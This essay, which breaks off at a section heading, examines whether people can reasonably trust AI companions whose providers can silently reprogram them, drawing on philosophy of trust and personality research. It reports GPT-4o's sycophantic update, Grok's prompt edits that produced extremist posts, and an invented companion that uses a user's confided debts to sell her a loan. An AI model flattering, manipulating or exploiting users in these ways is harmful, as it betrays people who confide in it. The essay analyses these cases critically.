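# Grounds for trusting artificial companions that can be reprogrammed

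## What artificial companions are and how their behaviour can be changed

An artificial companion is an AI system that a person uses over a long period for company, for support or to confide in, whether or not it was sold for that purpose. Some companions are apps that offer a character to talk to. Others are general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people use this way. People trust a friend partly because the friend's character is fairly stable, and partly because they have seen how the friend behaves. But whoever runs a companion's software can change its behaviour overnight, and the user may never be told.

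Mara, an invented user, has talked with the same companion app most evenings for two years. It has a name, a manner she likes and stored facts about her, including her mother's illness, the debts she has hidden from her husband and the job she wants to leave. She has told nobody else about some of these. The app updates itself, and Mara has sometimes noticed a small shift in its tone and put it down to her own mood.

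### From talking dolls to agents with a wallet

The idea of an artificial companion is older than the technology Mara uses. *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008) summarised a 2007 Oxford forum and described companions as software agents or robots that stay with an "owner" for long periods and learn the owner's preferences, habits and wishes. Its examples included Sony's robot dog Aibo, the seal-like robot Paro and a Japanese talking doll. The European research project behind the forum was building a Senior Companion to keep lonely people company and help them in emergencies, and a second agent to record its user's meals and exercise.

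Two years later, O'Hara (2010), in *Arius in Cyberspace*, gave a tighter definition of a companion as an agent whose purpose comes from one person's intentions and which holds a great deal of knowledge acquired from that person. He thought it might need to handle passwords or even bank accounts, and he called it "a relatively stable entity" with which people shy of technology could bond. Companions have since gained this knowledge and access to bank accounts, more or less as he expected. Their stability is doubtful, and so is the idea that one person's intentions settle their purpose, since a company that runs a companion for millions of people also has intentions for it.

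Estimates of how many people have an artificial companion depend on what counts as one. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a survey from Elon University in the United States, found that 27% of adult internet users had used a chatbot for some social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. This includes people who only wanted amusement. Among these users, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 31% had strong trust that their conversations were private. Far more of them used ChatGPT (83%) than Character.AI (8%), an app built around invented characters. Among young people, 33% said they had an AI companion in a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

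The newest products act as well as talk. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", which its *Introducing dots* presented as always-on agents. By December it was offering them to ordinary subscribers, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described them as assistants that learn what matters to a user and take on continuing responsibilities, such as watching an internet bill. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that American subscribers can approve those purchases through a ChatGPT wallet and that dots will soon have their own email addresses. OpenAI sells dots as assistants rather than friends, but an agent that knows its owner's habits and writes letters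 for her fits the descriptions of 2008 and 2010 rather better than Mara's app does.

### How a companion produces a reply

Nearly all of today's companions run on a language model, a program that continues text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Each step is a draw from

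p(next token | context, weights).

The weights are the numbers that training sets, and a large model has billions of them. The context is all the text the model receives for a given reply. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, even an unchanged system can answer the same question differently on different days, so Mara can conclude very little from one evening of odd replies.

Mara sees only her message and the reply, but the model receives much more text. The model itself keeps nothing between replies, so the app assembles the context afresh each time she writes. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider (the company or person who runs the companion and can change its software). It then includes a description of the persona, some notes from a memory store, the recent conversation and, last, her message. Separate programs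 may check her message before the model receives it and the reply before she sees it.

An artificial companion is made up of parts, and changing any of them can alter how it behaves. Reprogramming means any such change, whether to software, data or instructions. A version is one fixed combination of weights, instructions, filters and memory rules.

### The layers, and who can change them

The times below are typical ones; a careful provider will be slower.

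| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | For how many users | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider, or the company that supplies its model | Weeks to train, a day or two to install | Everyone, or a test group | At best a new version name |
| System prompt | The provider, or anyone with access to its code | Minutes | Everyone at once | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it |
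| Persona description | The user; the provider, for a character it wrote | Minutes | One user, or all who use the character | The part she wrote |
| Memory store | The user, the provider, an attacker who plants text | At once | One user; everyone, if the rules change | Often the saved notes, seldom the rules |
| Safety filters | The provider, sometimes under pressure from a state | Minutes to days | Everyone, or one country or age group | A refusal, without the reason |
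| Routing to another model | The provider | Message by message | Any group it chooses | Usually nothing |

Changing the weights means more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers take a model with general training and train it further on examples of good answers. Then they have it write replies, score the replies on various reward signals (such as correctness, safety and whether users like them), and adjust the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The mix of signals shapes the model's personality. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates of this kind, aimed at personality and helpfulness, all under the same model name.

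The system prompt and the persona description are plain text, so anyone with access can change them in minutes. Users write some of this text. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality. But providers generally train models to prioritise the provider's instructions over the user's. If Mara asks her companion to be blunt with her, a provider's instruction that she cannot see may override her request.

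Users seem to have more control over memory than over any other layer, though the provider writes the rules for what the software saves and when it retrieves a note. *Grok (x.ai) prompt* (phrawzty, 2025) reproduces what appears to be the April 2025 system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which includes directions for telling users how to make it forget a chat or how to switch memory off. Stored notes can affect a chatbot's manner as well as the content of its replies. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

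Filters block or replace text. Routing sends a message to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one for small talk and a more cautious one when the user seems distressed. There may be good reasons for this, but it means Mara's companion can change in the middle of a conversation, just when she has told it something important. For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed some 41,900 Reddit posts and comments. Participants found platform changes, such as new guardrails and the withdrawal of models, more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. These were devoted users from online communities, so the finding is weak evidence about casual users, who are the majority.

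People outside the provider can also change a companion's behaviour. An attacker may be able to do so without breaking into anything, because any text that reaches the context can influence the reply, and an agent that reads email routinely takes in text from strangers. A state normally works through the provider. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), a machine-written summary and so a weak source, mentions regulators in several countries restricting what Grok may produce. A new owner gets the provider's control of every layer, along with the memory store.

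A silent change is reprogramming that the user is not told about. It can have a benign purpose. For example, providers routinely test a candidate model on a small share of users before deciding whether to release it, and Mara could have spent a week in such a test. She cannot find out by asking her companion, because its answer comes from the same weights and context as everything else it produces, and it may have no record of what its provider did.

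### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI installed a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It didn't announce the change because it expected the difference to be subtle. The new version was sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, it aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Those are among the worst faults a confidant could have for someone in Mara's position.

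By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that free users got the old version back before paying users did, and puts the number of active users at 500 million. Someone who wrote to ChatGPT daily could have had the old weights on Wednesday, new weights on Saturday, new weights with a revised prompt on Monday and the old weights again by the following Wednesday, all under the same name.

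According to OpenAI, several changes that had each looked good alone did harm in combination. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The pre-release tests did not catch this because none of them measured sycophancy and users in the trial group liked the new model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

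This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company calls the part about training an early assessment. The admissions are easier to believe because they reflect badly on the company. By this account, OpenAI knew it had changed the model but did not know what the change would do. It has since promised to announce updates, "subtle" or not, and to list their known limitations. This is useful, but it would not have protected anyone in this case, because an honest notice on 25 April would have told Mara that the model had improved.

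### The edits to Grok's system prompt

Grok answers questions in private chats and posts replies on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version that posts on X, and Grok began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated topics. In a statement reprinted by the news site VentureBeat, Grok's developer, xAI, said that the edit was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI gave no name and few details. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when the chatbot briefly censored some sources. After the May incident, the company promised tighter review, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing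 site, so that the public could examine every change.

xAI made the next edits itself. In early July it instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) describes another new line in the public instructions, which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and invoking Hitler.

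xAI put the blame elsewhere. In the statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quoted, the company said that a software update on the night of 7 July had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. The fault was independent of the language model, according to the apology in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), and it left Grok susceptible to posts by X users, extremists included. So the weights had stayed as they were, and strangers' text had helped to steer the replies. xAI froze Grok's account on X, though people could go on talking to it in private, the broadcaster KEYT reported.

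One of the revived instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for that text and did not find it. Two months after promising to publish every change, xAI had run instructions it had never published, apparently by accident. Willison noted that the company was updating the public copy by hand. Nobody outside xAI can say how much of the July behaviour came from the published edits and how much from the unpublished ones.

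Few providers offer even that much. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. This seems to conflict with the Grok prompts that xAI keeps on GitHub, unless he no longer counted them. A published prompt covers only one of the six layers.

Mara's app belongs to neither company, and nothing like this may ever have happened to it, but she has no way of knowing. She could stop using it, but she might miss the conversations. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss them a lot, and another 40% a bit. Her mother is still ill and the debts are still secret. What could make it reasonable for her to go on confiding in the app?

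## The difference between trusting a companion and relying on it

Mara could go on using the app without trusting it. People rely on things they do not trust, such as a shelf or a rival's greed. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. Trust is reliance plus a further attitude, and philosophers disagree about what that attitude is. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) illustrates the difference with a story about Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will towards them. The usual test, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust".

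Suppose Mara's companion keeps her debts secret for two years. Then the provider updates it, and one evening, in its usual affectionate tone, the companion recommends a loan from a company that pays the provider a commission. It adds that her husband doesn't need to know. No other person has learned about the debts, but the provider is now using what she confided to sell her something. Mara feels betrayed, which raises the question of who, if anyone, betrayed her.

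### Who betrayed Mara?

For Baier, trusting people means depending on their good will, and so accepting that they could do harm. A person who trusts someone with a valued thing also gives them some discretion in looking after it. Baier's examples include a confidante. Someone who tells a friend her troubles trusts the friend to listen and to keep them private, but not usually to remove the cause. Mara had shared knowledge of her affairs, "not their management". So the loan offer would overstep even if it were kindly meant, much as Baier's babysitter oversteps by painting the nursery purple.

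Baier wrote about trust between people, and there are people behind the app. She describes a shopkeeper whose customers rely on his concern for profit but also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while this requires no sacrifice from him. If Mara vaguely assumed as much about the people who run the app, they betrayed her, even if she never put the assumption into words, because Baier allows for unconscious trust. For such trust to be reasonable, Baier requires good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. Unlike an old friend, a company that earns a commission when Mara borrows fails the weaker test, so she would need positive evidence that the people in charge care what happens to her.

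Karen Jones's 1996 account, which is close to Baier's, puts optimism about the other person's good will at the centre of trust. Jones has also written that this optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Mara restricted her inferences in this way when she noticed a shift in the app's tone and blamed her own mood. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones later defined trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you. The best evidence of this responsiveness is a change of conduct, as when a friend who is about to joke about money at dinner remembers what Mara told her and says nothing. The updated companion also behaved differently because of what Mara had confided, but at her expense. Somebody at the provider had noticed that users confide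 in the app and had treated this as a business opportunity, which makes that person untrustworthy in Jones's terms.

Katherine Hawley thought motives were irrelevant. On her 2014 definition, we trust a person to do something when we believe she is committed to it and rely on her to follow through. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) adopts this definition. The encyclopedia entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets someone else eat the rest. That person relies on the colleague but isn't owed an apology when nothing is left over, unless the two had planned to share lunch. So Mara would need evidence that somebody had made a commitment to her and was likely to keep it.

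Suppose a companion tells a user that her secret is safe, then after an update uses it to sell her something, and the terms she accepted permitted "personalised offers". If the terms settle what she was promised, nobody broke a commitment and so, for Hawley, nobody betrayed her. But if a provider is answerable for promises that its product writes in the first person, the provider betrayed her. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that the social role of AI systems is underspecified, and so are the norms of honesty that apply to them. A shop assistant who remembers what a customer said and recommends a product is doing their job, but a friend who takes a commission on the recommendation has done something wrong. They also discuss an accountant who keeps a promise to the boss by lying to the auditors. If a companion can have commitments at all, the updated one may likewise have kept a commitment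 to its provider.

According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley was also sceptical that people can trust groups, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to them. Her view might excuse the provider altogether. Bennett grants that her arguments shift the burden of proof to anyone who disagrees, and he answers them with an account based on commitments. This seems right for companies, since a firm that publishes a privacy policy has committed itself to something, whoever works there.

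Russell Hardin's account suits companies best because it doesn't require good will. In a passage from his 2002 book, reproduced by the research project InterPARES Trust, he explains trust as "encapsulated interest," meaning that I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. Cook points out in *Trust in Society* that affection can have the same effect, because people who love someone count that person's welfare as part of their own. For Hardin, evidence about the other party's interests makes trust reasonable. He argued in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992) that a long relationship is only one source of such evidence.

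A little arithmetic shows how this works for Mara. Let V be what the provider expects to earn from her if she stays, p the added chance that a sales pitch drives her away, and G the expected gain from the pitch. Leaving aside its reputation, the provider has a selfish reason to leave her secret alone only while

p × V > G.

Suppose Mara pays $10 a month and would otherwise stay three more years, so that V is $360. If the pitch adds a 5% chance that she leaves, it costs the provider $18 on average. If one user in five takes the loan and each loan brings in $200, the pitch earns an average of $40 per user, which more than covers that loss. Mara's attachment makes the pitch more profitable, because the more she would miss the companion, the smaller p becomes. On Hardin's account, she either misjudged the provider's incentive or was right about it until it changed.

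Mara, however, feels betrayed by the companion and hardly thinks about the company. In 1994, Richard Holton made this readiness to feel betrayed the mark of trust. When people we trust let us down, he wrote, we are not merely disappointed, "as we would if a machine let us down", a remark quoted in *Trusting social robots* (Sweeney, 2022). By this test Mara did trust the companion, but her feeling doesn't show that she had grounds to. As Sweeney applies Holton's view, betrayal makes sense only where one could reasonably expect the other party to know about the reliance. Mara would therefore need evidence that her companion can know that she relies on it, and many philosophers think no machine can know such a thing.

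### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The argument that people can only rely on machines runs as follows.

1. To trust something is to rely on it and also to take a further attitude, such as expecting good will, a kept commitment or some response to one's reliance.
2. This attitude fits only things that are capable of good will, commitments or such responses.
3. Today's AI systems are not capable of any of them.
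4. So people can rely on AI systems, but it is a mistake to trust them.

According to Sweeney, Ryan argued in 2020 that AI is not an appropriate recipient of trust because the traditional accounts of trust exclude it. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, gives the fullest case that AI lacks the capacities trustworthiness requires. Some philosophers think that a trustworthy party must act for the right reasons, others that it must treat people's reliance on it as a reason to do what they are relying on it to do, and others that it must share those people's values. Masotti finds that most current systems fail all three tests.

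Part of this case is outdated. Masotti compares AI systems to calculators, which don't treat anyone's reliance on them as a reason to give one answer rather than another. But when Mara writes that she has told nobody else, her sentence enters the context and changes the probabilities of the words in the reply. This may not be the same as treating her reliance as a reason, but the difference needs explaining. Jones did not rule out trusting machines in principle. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as writing in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

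Even if last month's companion responded to Mara's reliance as a friend does, that would help her less than one might expect. The provider was still able to remove that responsiveness overnight with an update, which nobody can do to a friend.

Mark Coeckelbergh rejects the demand for real capacities. Sweeney reports that in 2012 Coeckelbergh accepted that robots lack the agency that traditional accounts of trust presuppose, but argued that trust depends on how they appear to us within a social relationship. Robots seem trustworthy "if they are good players in the social game". People behave as though he were right. Sweeney cites a long study in which adults over 50 lived with a rabbit-shaped robot. One participant explained to the robot that there was little time to talk on Saturday because a son was visiting, and another reported trusting it only when it believed what it heard. Coeckelbergh's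 view is a convincing account of how trust arises, but it is a poor guide for Mara, because her companion played the social game as well on the night it recommended the loan as it had the week before.

Jonathan Tallant's example of misplaced trust is a five-year-old, Wiley, whose sister tricks him into thinking that his blackboard is communicating with him. Wiley trusts the blackboard and may well resent it when he learns the truth, but he should not have trusted it, because it isn't an agent. Sweeney replies that users of social robots, unlike Wiley, know on some level that the robot is an object and willingly go along with a pretence, so they do not take its friendly behaviour as proof of a friendly attitude. She argues that their trust must instead rest on an independent judgement that the robot is reliable as a product.

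This is sensible advice, though Sweeney may overestimate how well people remember that they are pretending. Many companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey had told AI things they kept from other people, which is a lot to risk on a pretence. Mara may enjoy her friendship with the app as a fiction, but she still has real debts. Her judgement of the product also applies only to the version she knew, which the provider can replace without telling her.

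Other philosophers redefine trust so that it covers machines, and *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) describes several of these accounts. For Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail, as people do with a rope or the ground. By this definition, Kant's neighbours did trust him once they stopped checking, and Mara trusted her app. Nickel, writing about medical AI, holds that we trust a diagnostic program when we give it discretion over something that matters to us and expect it to perform its function, and that we blame its designer if it fails.

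A function-based account of trust in companions must specify who decides what a companion is for. If its function is whatever the provider currently intends, the updated app is working perfectly and Mara has no complaint. She has one only if its function is what the provider told people when they signed up, because the app then began to malfunction on the night of the update. On that reading, the provider's public statements are part of her grounds for trust.

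Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust would serve people best. He wants a concept that distinguishes trust from reliance, helps to explain what people do, fits their emotional reactions and makes sense of distrust. He thinks either kind of concept would do if everyone shared it and knew what they were doing. In practice people use the word in different ways, and he worries that the narrow concept makes it harder to distrust machines. On Hawley's definition, for example, distrusting someone means believing that they have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it, so nobody can distrust a thing that is incapable of commitments. Mara would have to call her app unreliable, as she might a phone with a weak battery, when she means something harsher. Viehoff has a point, although Mara could still say that she distrusts the provider.

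### Why a warm manner is poor evidence

For two years, Mara has judged the companion mostly by its manner. This is a reasonable way to judge people. Masotti imagines a driver who has broken down on a deserted road and meets two strangers, one who sounds concerned and one who offers help in a monotone. Most drivers would sensibly prefer the first, because compassion moves people to relieve suffering. Guilt is also informative, since a friend who apologises for gossiping but shows no sign of feeling bad gives little reason to think she will stop. Chatbots readily produce displays of both emotions. Masotti assumes that chatbots have no emotions and concludes that these displays lead users to place unearned trust in them.

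The conclusion does not depend on whether machines have feelings. A sign is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that trustworthy parties show it more often than untrustworthy ones do. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | trustworthy) / P(sign | untrustworthy).

The fraction is well above one for a person, because faking concern every evening for two years is hard work, but it is probably close to one for a companion. Users like a sympathetic tone, so training tends to reward it, and a provider that wants to sell loans has good reason to keep it. The fraction could even fall below one, as it may have with the flattering GPT-4o.

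Cook summarises work by Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta on what they call the secondary problem of trust, which is that before deciding whether to trust a person, one has to decide whether to trust the signs of their trustworthiness. Human impostors have to learn to mimic these signs, whereas developers can train them directly into a companion used by millions of people, without intending to deceive anyone.

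If Mara complains about the loan offer, the companion will probably apologise, perhaps movingly. A friend's guilt is evidence of how they will act next month, because guilt tends to change what people do. The companion's apology affects only that conversation unless the app saves a note of her complaint, and even then an instruction from the provider may override the note. Masotti concludes that developers must either make these systems trustworthy or prevent them from eliciting trust. If the companion expressed less emotion, Mara would lose a bad reason for confiding in it, but also some of the comfort she uses the app for.

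### The evidence Mara would need

An old worry is that asking for evidence is itself a failure of trust. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who trusts another person to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car. By the end of the journey, the trust seems to have gone. The entry allows that some precautions, such as contingency plans, are compatible with trust. Checking a doctor's qualifications once and then leaving the doctor to work seems compatible too. Even if trusting means no longer asking, as Nguyen defines it, someone still has to judge when it is safe to stop asking.

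People sometimes have good reasons to trust without evidence. A parent may give a teenager an important task in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more trustworthy. Mara cannot expect this of her app, because confiding in it more will not make its next version more discreet. What she shares will also give the provider more information to use for selling.

A user needs grounds for trusting a companion whichever account of trust is right, but different accounts require different grounds, and an update can undermine each kind in a different way.

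| Account | What Mara would need evidence of | What could go wrong after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Baier: good will | The people in charge care what happens to her | A new owner may not care |
| Jones: responsiveness | Whoever she counts on takes that into account, for her benefit | The software still adapts to her needs, but in order to exploit them |
| Hawley: commitment | Someone has undertaken to protect her secrets and keeps such undertakings | The provider rewrites the terms along with the software |
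| Hardin: encapsulated interest | The provider gains more by keeping her than by using her secrets | A new line of business reverses the sum |
| Holton: readiness to feel betrayed | The companion can know that she relies on it | The new version lacks whatever made this possible |
| Nickel: function | The companion has a settled purpose and serves it | The provider gives it another purpose |
| Sweeney: product reliability | The product behaves as she expects | Her evidence concerns an earlier version |

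Hardly anyone goes through such a list with a friend. People form a view of the friend's character and use it in place of most of these checks.

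## Stable character as a ground for trusting people

Mara's old friend Ruth has known for a year that Mara wants to leave her job and, as far as Mara can tell, has told nobody. Next month Ruth will sit beside Mara's manager at a wedding. Ruth has never been in that position before, so Mara cannot use a list of Ruth's past acts to predict what she will do. Mara is counting on Ruth's character, meaning her lasting dispositions to notice, value and do certain things across many situations.

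In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, the philosopher John Doris (1998) doubts that most people have stable dispositions such as courage. Someone who did have such a trait, he explains, would act on it in situations that call for it with a probability markedly above chance. If we know that Jim is courageous, for example, we expect him to do his duty on a sinking ship, even if we have never seen him on one. Kant's neighbours knew only his habits, so they could predict his walk but not whether he would return a lost purse.

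### From past acts to future conduct

Mara's reasoning about the wedding has four steps, and each takes something for granted.

1. She observes acts. Ruth has kept several confidences. This assumes that Mara would have heard about any that Ruth broke.
2. She infers a disposition. Ruth kept quiet because she is discreet. This assumes that circumstances don't explain her silence equally well. Perhaps nobody ever asked her.
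3. She assumes that the disposition will persist. Either nothing will change Ruth before the wedding, or Mara will notice in time.
4. She expects certain conduct. Ruth will say nothing to the manager. This assumes that her discretion extends to unfamiliar situations and is strong enough for this one, wine included.

If Mara is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, she should be only about 66% sure that Ruth will keep quiet for the reason Mara has in mind. Psychologists have studied at length whether character persists and whether it extends to new situations, and they have much stronger evidence that it persists.

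### How stable people are

The usual measure is rank-order stability. Researchers give the same people a personality test twice, years apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation (r) of 1 means that everyone has kept their place in the ranking, and 0 means that the old ranking is useless for predicting the new one. To make the numbers between easier to read, take two people at random. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that whoever scored higher the first time also scores higher the second time is

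1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) collected 3,217 correlations between people's trait scores at two times, drawn from 152 studies, and adjusted them to a common interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. At these averages, two people aged 50 to 70 have about a 77% chance of keeping their order on a trait over that interval, and two children about 60%.

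A later meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), used only studies published since 2005, with rank-order data on 178,503 people. It confirmed that rank-order stability rises in early life but found little further increase after 25. It also found narrow traits less stable than broad ones. This matters for Mara because most of this research concerns the "Big Five" (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and keeping a friend's secrets is a much narrower trait than any of them.

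Personality traits are less stable over longer intervals. A review by Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, gives stabilities of 0.4 to 0.6 over ten years and about 0.2 over thirty or more. Part of this apparent change is error in the tests. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a post on a psychology blog, discusses an older estimate by Conley that removes this error and puts stability at 0.98 from one year to the next. If change continues at that rate, stability after t years is 0.98^t, or 0.82 after ten years and 0.36 after fifty. The fifty-year figure is close to the 0.31 that *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) found, after a similar correction, in Americans tested fifty years apart. Conley's estimate is rough because few of the studies behind it lasted more than ten years. Young people also change faster. *When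 Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* found stabilities of about 0.70 for agreeableness and conscientiousness over four years of college, where Conley's rate would give 0.92.

People can keep the same ranking on a trait while all of them change, so Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, looked at average levels, using eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. From one year to the next, the averages moved by 0.017 to 0.026 standard deviations, depending on the trait. From age 15 to 90, these small movements, counting both rises and falls, added up to 1.9 standard deviations for conscientiousness, more than for self-esteem or life satisfaction. The 887 Americans they questioned had expected personality to change less than almost anything else about a person. Mara probably shares this mistake, but it will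 hardly affect her judgement of what Ruth will be like next month.

Even upheavals change personality less than one might expect. Bleidorn and colleagues found no consistent evidence that major traumatic events change people's traits. The best-supported effects came from starting a first romantic relationship and from leaving school for college or work. In *Differential personality change earlier and later in the coronavirus pandemic*, American adults showed stabilities of 0.65 to 0.78, similar to those in ordinary times. Some individuals change a great deal despite these averages. In the fifty-year study, 20% to 60% of people had changed reliably on any given trait.

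### The situationist challenge

A person may keep the same dispositions for years and still behave differently from one setting to another. Hartshorne and May (1928), in *Studies in deceit*, published early evidence of how much. According to Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, they used 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control on 10,865 schoolchildren in class, at home, at play and in athletics. The average correlation between any two tests was only about 0.20, so a child who would not steal might well cheat. By the formula above, a child who was more honest than another on one test had about a 56% chance of also being the more honest of the two on a second.

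Seventy years later John Doris and Gilbert Harman used findings like these to argue against the philosophical tradition that goes back to Aristotle, who thought good character "firm and unchangeable". Their position is called situationism. Doris's first example is an experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 who had just found a dime that the experimenters had planted in the coin slot, 14 helped her. Of the 25 who had found nothing, one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) mentions problems in replicating this result, though other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern.

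In another experiment, students at a theological seminary passed a man slumped and groaning in an alley on their way to give a talk, which for some of them was about the Good Samaritan. Croom reports that 63% of those with time to spare offered help, against 10% of those who thought they were late. The hurried students may have overridden their compassion, but Doris suggests that some were too rushed to notice that the man needed help. If so, even their moral perception depended on how much time they thought they had.

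Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments bear most directly on trust, because he also asked people what they expected. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. People in a separate group predicted that they themselves would stop at about 150 volts on average, and none predicted going past 300. They thought at most one or two people in a hundred would go to the maximum of 450, but 65% did in the standard version. People who judge by character can evidently be very wrong about how others will behave in a situation the judges have never seen.

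From such results Doris concluded that people "typically lack character". Harman, in an abstract reproduced on PhilArchive, denied that there was any evidence for character traits "in the relevant sense" and wanted people to stop attributing them. Clarke replied in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that the errors people make about strangers in laboratories may not be widespread in their everyday judgements of one another. People also seem to behave better in real emergencies than in some of the laboratory ones. The encyclopedia entry cites a study of 219 street conflicts recorded on security cameras, in which at least one bystander intervened in 91% of cases. On average, though, 16 people were present and fewer than four of them intervened.

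Situationists accept that people have some stable traits. Doris distinguishes stability, which is behaving the same way whenever a similar situation recurs, from consistency, which is behaving that way across very different situations. Someone may eat moderately in restaurants every week for years and still drink too much at home. Doris accepts stable "local" traits of this kind and rejects only broad ones. If he is right, Mara can go on expecting Ruth to be discreet over coffee with their usual friends, but has little basis for predicting what she will do at the wedding. Doris also warns that we judge even close friends from a limited number and variety of occasions.

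The psychologist Seymour Epstein answered in 1979 that single acts are the wrong thing to compare. He had people keep daily records for several weeks and found that one day's behaviour predicted another's poorly, whereas averages over many days predicted each other well. William Fleeson later asked people several times a day how they were acting. Most were outgoing at some hours and withdrawn at others, yet each person's average stayed much the same from one week to the next. The arithmetic is simple. If any two single acts correlate at r, then two averages of n acts each correlate at

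n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With Hartshorne and May's 0.20, averages of 20 tests would correlate at 0.83.

Averaging over many acts makes traits a workable subject for psychology, and it would satisfy an employer who cares about a year's work. It reassures somebody with a secret less, because a friend who is discreet on average can do all the damage in one evening. However many acts Mara averages, the correlation between that average and one new act cannot exceed the square root of r, the correlation between two single acts. Here that limit is 0.45, which gives her at best about a 65% chance of guessing which of two friends will be more discreet on a given night.

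Mara can do better by knowing Ruth's particular pattern. Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book did much to start the psychologists' version of this dispute, later studied children at a summer camp with several colleagues. They found that one child was unlikely to become verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, while another reacted differently. On their account, the lasting part of a personality is a set of if-then patterns, so behaviour changes with the situation even when the person has not changed. *Errors about errors*, Sreenivasan's reply to the situationists, likewise argues that the experiments ignored how the subjects themselves understood the situation. An old friend often knows such things. If Ruth keeps secrets well until her third glass of wine, Mara can ask the bride to seat Ruth elsewhere. Doris similarly advises a married person who values fidelity to decline a candlelit dinner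 with a flirtatious colleague rather than rely on good character after drinking.

Ruth's character is therefore a ground for trusting her, though a weaker one than most people think. It is strongest in familiar situations and among people who know each other's weak points. Much of its strength depends on the evidence that adults change slowly.

### How people change

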